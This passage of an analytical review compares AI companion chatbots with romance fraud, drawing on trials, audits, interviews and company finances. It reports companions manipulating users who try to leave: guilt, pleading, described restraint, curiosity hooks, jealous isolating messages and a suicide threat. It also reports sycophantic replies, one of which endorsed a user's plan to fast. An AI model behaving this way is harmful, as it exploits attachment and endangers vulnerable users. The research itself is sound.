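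Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose the £12 an hour they earned from the study. Losing this income might explain some of the rise, but not why people with warm versions of the chatbot were sadder than people with cold ones, because both groups were paid the same.

The researchers also looked at what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, in their own time, or leave at once. Overall, 44% said goodbye, though some may have done so only to be polite. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

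After four weeks, people who had used a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later.

None of this came with better emotional or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the emotional score and 0.04 on the social score, and neither difference was statistically significant. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

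People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, while the political group had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

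### One extra case per 23 people

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit the pattern of dependence. But this figure covers all five versions, including the cold ones, so it does not show how many people became dependent because of warmth. For that, the researchers calculated the "number needed to harm", the number of people who must use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern:

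number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with warm version − risk with cold version)

The researchers found one extra case of the pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that among 1,000 people, about 254 would show the pattern with a warm version and about 210 with a cold one. About one in four users of the warm versions showed the pattern, but most of them would probably have shown it with a cold version too, so the figure doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent.

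Comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one lowers the number needed to harm from 23 to 11. The implied risks are about 27% and 18%, respectively. This comparison is closer to how people use companions, and the evidence for a difference is stronger (p = 0.002, against p = 0.025 for the earlier comparison, both one-sided).

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by the direction of each change, not its size, so someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point could count as a case. The rise in distress in the final week may also have added some cases. And because the trial used a cold chatbot for comparison, it cannot show how many cases there would have been without any chatbot.

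### How well this matches romance fraud

Everyone in the trials knew they were talking to an AI, but the results suggest that people can still form a mild attachment. Attachment took repeated contact, as grooming does. A single session did not make people want more AI companionship later.

Other results fit the comparison less well. People grew most attached to the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5), and the warmest one put them off. Kirk and colleagues compare this reaction to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Many fraudsters succeed despite declaring their love within days, perhaps because their victims believe they are talking to a person. If people react the same way to commercial chatbots as they did in the study, a company that selects chatbots by retention might end up with a moderately warm one. Such a product would be less conspicuous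 than one that professes love, and people might grow more attached to it.

Giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on how much people liked it or grew attached to it, though they did notice the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. In romance fraud, remembering what victims confide is a large part of the work. Warm versions without memory also seemed to remember more than cold ones did, so warmth may create some of the feeling of being known that a fraudster creates by taking notes.

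Each person's chatbot stayed equally warm throughout, so the trial did not test staged escalation. This is its main limitation for this comparison. Researchers could test escalation by starting everyone at λ = 0, raising λ slightly every few days for half of them, and checking whether those people accept a level of warmth in week four that puts newcomers off. If they did, it would be good evidence that small steps matter.

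Each week, participants discussed with the chatbot whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to stay in the study. The published results don't cover whether the chatbot influenced these decisions, which Kirk and colleagues plan to report separately. Those results could show whether participants who had grown attached to the chatbot were more likely to donate.

### Are chatbots getting warmer?

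Kirk and colleagues compared commercial models with the trial versions by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another AI model scored the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on average. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the trial model would have at λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between the unchanged version and the one that produced the most attachment.

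The trend does not show why models became warmer. Training for engagement is one explanation, but companies also train models to be pleasant, and users may have asked for warmer replies. The analysis used single replies, so it could not detect whether models grow warmer during a long relationship. It also ends in 2025, so it may not describe current models.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time on it each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The researchers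 adjusted for initial loneliness, but someone whose month was going badly might have both talked for longer and become lonelier.

The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot and the topic, and those results are less alarming. Some people typed, some spoke to a neutral voice, and some spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. People with the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than people who typed.

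However, that figure adjusts for how long people talked, and the engaging voice kept them talking longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). If a design makes people dependent by getting them to talk more, the adjustment would hide part of the effect. For a product built to keep users engaged, the total effect would be more informative than the adjusted one.

The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found that people who discussed set personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. In the UK trial, emotional conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points out of 100. This may be partly because the trials measured different things. The dependence scale measured distress at separation and needing the chatbot, while the reliance questions covered whether people wanted to discuss problems with it and had used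 its advice. The comparison groups also differed, since the UK participants who did not discuss emotions had to debate policy.

Another result from the OpenAI and MIT trial suggests that a dependence scale can miss a change in whom people turn to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics. So the people who talked about personal matters were less dependent by one measure, but more willing to take their problems to a chatbot instead of a person. This result covers only stated preferences, which people may not have acted on.

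### Why studies of loneliness disagree

Some research finds that companions make people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot each day for a week. Their average rating fell from 36.6 before a conversation to about 29 afterwards. In the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas, who co-wrote the study, calls this relief "acute rather than durable" because it did not build up from one session to the next. Loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that did not use the chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in.

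In the UK trial, mood improved after conversations but health did not improve over the month, which is consistent with short-lived relief. Such relief gives people a reason to come back without changing what made them lonely. A good film does the same, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of dependence.

Studies that measure loneliness over weeks mostly find that chatbots do little to reduce it. In an experiment described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student they did not know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did, but it did not reduce loneliness any more than the journal. After the study, students were more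 likely to keep texting their human partner than to keep talking to Sam. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using Replika or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, and people who wanted company were more likely to see it that way. If dependence is concentrated in such people, it could easily fail to show up in an average over all participants.

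De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without one. The comparison group had no assigned activity, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped or whether any daily routine would have done the same. Some people may get much more from a companion than these averages suggest. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives.

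In the most recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, although their broader wellbeing did not change.

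About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot can therefore replace human contact without any show of affection, by answering questions that people used to ask each other. This weakens the comparison with romance fraud, because heavy users could lose ties to other people for reasons other than a bond with the chatbot.

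The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and may have expected a long break to do them good. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could also have affected the result.

In all these trials, ordinary participants use the AI only briefly. Ten minutes a day for a month is far less time than some people spend with a companion, and researchers who pay people to talk every day cannot tell who would otherwise have stopped. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to resemble victims of romance fraud.

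### Following users for a year

Studies of existing companion users cover heavier use, but these users are not a random sample. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest, especially if they used it intensively. They also had smaller social networks, so they may have been unhappy before they started. Overall, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, which suggests that the reason for using a chatbot matters as well as the amount.

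Following the same people over time helps to show which behaviour came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told the chatbots more about themselves, even when the analysis adjusted for how much they had done both before. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

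This is some evidence that relationships with chatbots deepen over time. But the increase was calculated without 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, many of whom may never have grown attached. The share who described a romantic or intimate partner barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%. One might expect a larger rise if the chatbots were leading people towards closer relationships.

People who were still heavily engaged after a year had lower wellbeing, which the researchers link mainly to spending less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so the figures would look much the same if some people had lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to a chatbot.

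Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year and found that the results depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. They call their analyses exploratory. Loneliness could be both a cause and a result of turning to AI, in which case each effect would look stronger than it is in a study that measures people only once.

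People who already have an AI companion may bond easily with new chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 companion users an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw their own companion. They may have learned to relate to chatbots this way, or people already inclined to do so may be more likely to take up companions.

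Conversation records offer a check on what people say about themselves. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 records donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play. They looked for signs of overreliance, defined as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens people's own judgement. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the records, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. The 63.2% figure sounds high partly because some records were long and a single message was enough for a record to count. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained a sign of overreliance. The 10.5% figure would leave out harm outside the chat, such as a neglected friendship, unless the user mentioned it.

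### Teenagers

Most of these studies recruited only adults, although companions are popular with teenagers. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. This could mean that teenagers are replacing people with companions, or that they had questions too embarrassing to ask anyone they know.

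*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is a study of teenage overreliance on AI companions, based on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. Posters described companions as a comfort, a way to explore their identity and a place to practise difficult conversations. Some also wrote about being unable to stop using them, withdrawing from friends and falling behind at school. Posters felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

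These posts cannot show how common such problems are, because the researchers found them by searching for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse. A teenager who uses a companion happily for a few weeks and then loses interest has little reason to post about it, and would probably not have appeared in the study. The researchers also could not verify anyone's age. When they checked 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the language model had labelled as teenage met their criteria, but the model had missed about a quarter of the posts that did.

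## How companions deepen the relationship and discourage leaving

Studies of dependence mostly record what users feel and do, but other researchers have examined companions' replies for relational dark patterns. A relational dark pattern is a design or reply that uses a person's sense of a relationship to serve the product at that person's expense. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an audit of five companion apps, counts dark patterns whether or not the designer intended them, so finding one in a reply doesn't show why the chatbot produced it.

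### What happens after a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion app before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations. The software can use a goodbye as a sign that a user, often a very engaged one, is about to leave.

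To find out how companions respond to that notice, the researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps. A language model played the user every time. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers' abstract nevertheless calls these "real farewells", and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes users announcing that they meant to leave.

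Two of the researchers judged each reply. They found manipulation in 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion that they had included as a contrast, and none of its replies was manipulative. Counting Flourish, the rate falls to 31%. The other apps differed widely, from 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie to 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. (The paper's closing discussion still speaks of "nearly half", which does not match these results.)

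The replies classed as manipulative varied widely in severity. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which people also say to departing guests without manipulating them. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. About 13% of them, or roughly one in twenty of all replies from the five apps, described physically restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

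These companions pleaded with users to stay after only four exchanges with a stranger, whereas a romance fraudster has usually spent weeks making such a plea believable. The audit is therefore evidence that the companions pressure users to stay, but not that they build up to it in stages.

### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and sent a goodbye when instructed to. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these manipulative replies, or a blander neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

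| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

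News reports often repeat that manipulative farewells raise engagement up to 14-fold. That figure comes from farewells that hint there is one more thing to say, which naturally leads people to ask what it is. People sent over 14 times as many messages after the hint as after a neutral farewell, a large multiple because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral one. The hint added about three messages, fifteen words and 82 seconds per person.

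Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may have been explaining their behaviour after the fact.

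The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which the person kept writing. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. Even after Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm, some people offered to come back later. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude, which the ratings had not shown. That engagement would be useless to a company that wanted people to enjoy the product, but it would still count as activity.

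In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. This weakens the parallel with romance fraud, in which the offender's request depends on trust built beforehand. Trust seems unnecessary for arousing curiosity, though it might be necessary for a plea to work. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt had no effect because nobody had known Jessie long enough to feel any. Their experiments provide little evidence of how the same plea would affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

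The tactics that sound worst are also risky for companies. Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit, while the hint did not. In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said this was because people are bad at noticing that the hint is manipulative. But readers in his own study rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so perhaps they noticed and did not much mind. Noticing may still help, since De Freitas (2026) reported in a lecture also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that curiosity does less to keep people from leaving when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. People notice some tactics more easily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies, and found that they readily objected to sexual role-play or false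 authority but often took flattery for normal chatbot politeness.

Like the first meeting that a romance fraudster keeps promising, the hint makes a person wait for something the other side is holding back. The fraudster can keep this up for months, but the hint's effect in the experiment lasted only a minute or two. Keeping someone for another minute also doesn't necessarily bring them back. De Freitas notes that in Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up after four weeks.

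### Proposals, neediness and threats

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories, so the study does not rely only on their memories.

In several cases the chatbot was the first to suggest a more committed relationship. A woman who used Claude and Gemini, both general assistants, received an essay that ended by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what this meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A Character.AI companion told another woman that it wanted to spend the rest of its time with her, which she took as a kind of proposal.

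Fraudsters also hurry to get engaged, which helps them because a fiancé can ask for help that a stranger cannot. Neither woman described a request that followed from her companion's declaration. Companions would resemble romance fraud much more closely if a company charged for the next stage of a romance, or if users stayed mainly because they now felt committed.

Companions also asked for care. One woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved it, and would not accept her answer when she swore she did. A man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Offenders feign vulnerability too, but usually to prepare a later request for money, whereas the companion's request for reassurance itself takes up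 the user's time and attention.

When another man, who is autistic, complained about his family, his companion claimed that its own family had hated its autism. He felt that they could relate to each other. This closely resembles the way fraudsters trade invented confidences for real ones, except that he knew he was talking to software.

In the most serious case, a woman dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. She did not know the book, and at first the character seemed like a gentleman. Later it called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party because she would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

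Insults, control over clothing and threats of suicide all occur in abusive relationships between people, so this behaviour is closer to coercive control than to the friendly early months of a fraud. The threat did not keep the customer.

One woman's quarrels with her companion had a more obvious commercial result. The companion would angrily "block" her, and she had to win it back. These arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to continue. Pam, one of the fraud victims Whitty interviewed, similarly sent money after a break-up and reconciliation, but her offender had staged the quarrel to get paid. The companion's company set the message limit, but nobody has shown that the company had anything to do with the quarrels.

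Chen and Hiniker studied sixteen people, too few to show how common any of this is. They recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share in response to prompts about memorable moments. Participants would rarely have chosen uneventful conversations in which the companion behaved well.

### Agreement that does harm

Fraudsters mirror a victim's interests and values to win trust. AI companions also agree with their users, and two 2026 audits examined what happens when those users are vulnerable.

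For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) built nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an identity as an incel (a man who blames women for his lack of a partner). Each one first got to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend over 40 exchanges, then led it into risky subjects. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 91% were supportive or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit.

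A language model judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, and nearly all of those were supportive. When a simulated user announced a dangerous plan and Replika responded with support, the reply was harmful 72% of the time. One user with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to help her stick to the plan. The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI and found a higher overall rate of harmful replies, 35.7%.

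These rates describe conversations that the researchers had steered towards danger, so ordinary users would see far fewer harmful replies. The 15.2% is also uncertain because the judging model disagreed with human reviewers on 13% of replies, a rate almost as high as the rate of harmful replies. The pattern is more convincing than the exact rate because it appeared on both apps and redirecting the user rarely did harm.

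A fraudster mirrors the victim's dream of a house by the sea because the dream will justify an investment. Replika's agreement has no such specific aim, since its maker gains nothing when a user skips meals. But the maker could gain if people like the companion because it always takes their side. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her.

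Evidence from real conversations is more mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and 386 from a four-week experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of user message. When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked questions and offered warmth, while GPT-4.1 gave advice. Among distressed users, Replika was 13 percentage points less likely to endorse the beliefs of those with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, the opposite of what we would expect from simple flattery. The comparison rests on few conversations, and the researchers call it exploratory.

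Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask a follow-up question when users described inner distress, and more likely to set limits or refer them elsewhere. The chance of a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. Chu and colleagues regard this as a loss of support. Chen and Hiniker, by contrast, count the follow-up question at the end of nearly every reply as a way of coaxing users to stay. Both could be right, since the same question can help one person think and keep another up late. Checking whether the questions stop when the user wants to leave might distinguish care from pressure, which counting them will not do.

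### Isolation from other people

Jean Booth's supposed soldier turned her against her sisters by attacking them. Companions more often took the milder approach of presenting themselves as the one who understands. When a woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not see how precious it was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand. It did not tell her to avoid her parents, but someone who hears this after every family argument might still come to prefer the companion's company.

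A companion on Character.AI also sent openly jealous messages. When a woman mentioned her human boyfriend, it asked why she had another man. She began calling him her "boy best friend", which got a slightly better response. She was hiding her boyfriend from the software, whereas victims of romance fraud often hide the fraudulent relationship from people close to them. She disliked the jealousy but visited him anyway, and during the visit the companion sent notifications asking why she was not with it and claiming that it could be better.

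In the Replika audit, 47% of the replies were harmful in conversations where simulated users with depression talked about withdrawing from people. One harmful reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In a scenario about infidelity, Replika suggested that choosing it over a human partner could lead to something better.

Companions do not always pull users away from other people. When one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead, it agreed that she should, and added that she would always have it in the meantime. A fraudster would risk exposure by giving that advice, because friends are most likely to expose the fraud. A companion has no secret identity for friends to uncover, so its maker has less reason to want users isolated, though it may still want them to spend their evenings with the companion.

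Companions can therefore weaken users' ties to other people through what they say as well as the time they take up. None of these studies measured whether people who received such replies later saw less of their friends.

### Where the replies come from

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". Their interviews show that companions hold on to users, but not that they were designed to. Tuning for retention is one possible cause, since rewarding continued conversation penalises a companion for saying goodbye gracefully. De Freitas and colleagues don't identify a single cause, and list model optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities.

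The differences between apps are the best evidence that companies' decisions matter. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) accept that such behaviour can arise without intent but argue that these differences often point to design. Flourish's score of zero shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. The other five companies must at least have tolerated replies they could have prevented. But Flourish is a wellness coach rather than a lover or a fictional character, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning for retention.

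Two other results from the farewell studies are hard to explain if the companions were tuned to retain users. Chai, which has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five apps, though its methods may have changed since 2023. The companions also mostly used the tactics that worked worst. Complaints about leaving early and pleas of neglect were the most common, but they kept people the shortest time, and the pleas made people want to quit. The hint, which worked best and annoyed people least, made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies. A system that had learned from millions of goodbyes how to keep people talking should have used the hint more often.

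Imitation of romantic fiction would explain this better. Language models learn from human writing, and possessive lovers who beg, sulk and block the door are common in novels and fan fiction. The reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm is written as a stage direction between asterisks, as in online role-play. A model continuing such a scene can make the lover plead without ever having been rewarded for retaining users. Imitation would also explain the companions that kept turning conversations sexual after users had asked them to stop, which seems unlikely to keep those users.

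Some characters are possessive because a person wrote them that way. The companion that threatened suicide came from a book, and the farewell audit used popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which each offer many. User-written characters cannot explain the result for Replika, which provides its own companion and still produced manipulative replies 31% of the time. They also don't entirely excuse the apps with many characters. If an app promotes the characters that people talk to most, and possessive ones hold attention, the app will show more possessive characters to new users, which selects for engagement even if nobody trained the model for it.

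Users also steer companions. One man said that his ChatGPT companion had climbed into his bed uninvited, but he had set up the scene, with the two of them sleeping in separate rooms. Six of the 16 interviewees had their romance with a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok), and few people would say that these products exist to sell romance. The excerpts may also leave out earlier messages in which a user asked for a jealous or needy partner. The behaviour alone therefore does not prove that a company meant to retain users, though it remains possible, since OpenAI once chose a version of ChatGPT partly because more people came back to it. Users' prompting cannot explain the results of the farewell audit, in which the simulated user made only friendly small talk.

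Intent is easier to establish for the features around the conversation, because somebody had to build them. Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu, an app of mostly anime characters, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever a user closes a chat. Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's reminder to take a break puts "keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to stop in small plain text. The company behind the jealous notifications must have decided that companions would message users who were away, even if the model generated the jealous wording.

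An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could write one even-tempered character and one possessive character, then run both on several companion apps and on a model that hasn't been trained for engagement. If only the possessive character pleads with users to stay, and does so on every system, the way it was written is the cause. If the even-tempered character also pleads on the model not trained for engagement, imitation of fiction is the likelier cause. If it pleads only on the commercial apps, the likeliest explanation would be the companies' training or instructions, and their records would show which.

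## What is taken from the user: money, time, data and the companion itself

An AI companion that pleads with a user not to log off asks for a few more minutes, whereas a romance fraudster asks for money. Companions match the fraud in what they take only if users give up something substantial that they would have refused to give at the start.

### A subscription compared with a fraud

Paid companion apps tend to cost $10 to $20 a month, or $120 to $240 a year, according to *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a 2025 Scientific American article first published in Nature. The average loss in the FBI's romance category in 2025 was about $40,000 per complaint, roughly 170 to 330 times the price of a year's subscription. That category probably misses many romance-baiting cases, so the average is only a rough guide to how much victims of that crime lose.

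The gap is narrower for a typical victim. The median loss reported to the FTC seems to have been $2,020, which would pay for an AI companion for between 8 and 17 years. A devoted user could eventually spend more than many victims lose.

The more important difference is that the cost of the fraud grows, while a flat subscription fee does not lead to a larger one. Subscribers know next month's charge, get the conversations they pay for and can cancel. When Jean Booth first sent money to her supposed soldier, she could not have known that she would eventually send more than $90,000. In romance baiting, fake investment returns make each larger deposit look safe.

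A posted price also lets people decide whether a companion is worth the money before they become attached to it. This protects them less when the app starts out free, because they may not think about the price until they have a companion they do not want to lose.

### Charges that come after the bond

Replika lets users choose their type of relationship but charges for some types, such as partner or spouse. Someone who starts with a free friend and falls in love with it would meet the charge just when they most wanted to pay. The charge would then count as an ask, because the earlier closeness prepares the user to pay, though the sum is small and the user can see what it buys. For people who want a romantic partner from the first day, the same charge is an ordinary price.

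A request may be harder to refuse when it comes from the companion. Claire Boine, a law researcher who tried Replika, told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded the app, it sent her a message saying "I miss you" and offering her a selfie. She does not mention a charge. Like the pleas to stay after four exchanges, the message used the language of a long relationship before any bond could have formed.

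Dating apps have used affection more directly to sell subscriptions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites Match Group, which sent people notifications hinting that someone liked them to get them to return or subscribe. The company is now under a permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission. The supposed admirer was a stranger, so the tactic relied on hope rather than attachment, whereas a companion using it would already know the user.

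Some apps also sell tokens or virtual gifts. If the app doesn't limit how many a person can buy, these sales are closer to fraud than a subscription is, because a user who wants to please or win back a companion can keep spending. The woman whose quarrels with her companion used up her free messages faced a mild version of this problem.

### Who pays, and how much

Companion companies rarely publish detailed accounts, but Character.AI had to disclose some of its finances when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. The app had about 12 million monthly users, which gives the following averages.

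| | Total per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August 2026) | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising (August 2026) | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | $0.67–0.75 |

If Character.AI's subscribers paid $10 to $20 a month, there were 140,000 to 280,000 of them, or about 1% to 2% of users. Scam compounds also take money from a small share of the people they contact, but they drop the others within days, whereas Character.AI's chatbots kept talking to millions of people who never paid.

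The people who pay may well be the most attached, but the company's figures cannot show this. The declaration gives no subscriber count, and it attributes the growth in subscription revenue, from $0.6 million a month in January 2024, to marketing and other efforts. Even if subscribers were more attached than other users, they might simply be the people who use the app most and get the most for their money. A company could test whether closeness makes people more likely to subscribe by showing the price to some new users on their first day and to others after a month, then comparing the share of each original group that paid. If it does, the share should be higher in the second group, even counting those who left before seeing the price.

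Chen and Hiniker write in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that the companies behind companions profit when users invest in the relationship. But Character.AI was losing money. Its costs were $13–14 million a month, 45% of which went to computing. If that share held in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the app's entire revenue. Each additional hour of free conversation may therefore have cost the company more than it brought in, although a large and devoted audience still helps attract investors and advertisers.

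A company in this position has a strong reason to earn more from its existing users. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and raised its advertising revenue fivefold in 13 months. For someone who had joined in 2023, the advertisements came after the bond had formed, as requests for money do in romance fraud. But newcomers saw advertisements too, so their timing depended on the company's finances rather than the stage of each user's relationship.

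The advertisements came from outside networks, not from the characters. A companion that recommended products in conversation would more closely resemble a romance fraudster asking for money, particularly since participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment mostly followed a manipulative AI's recommendations.

### Time

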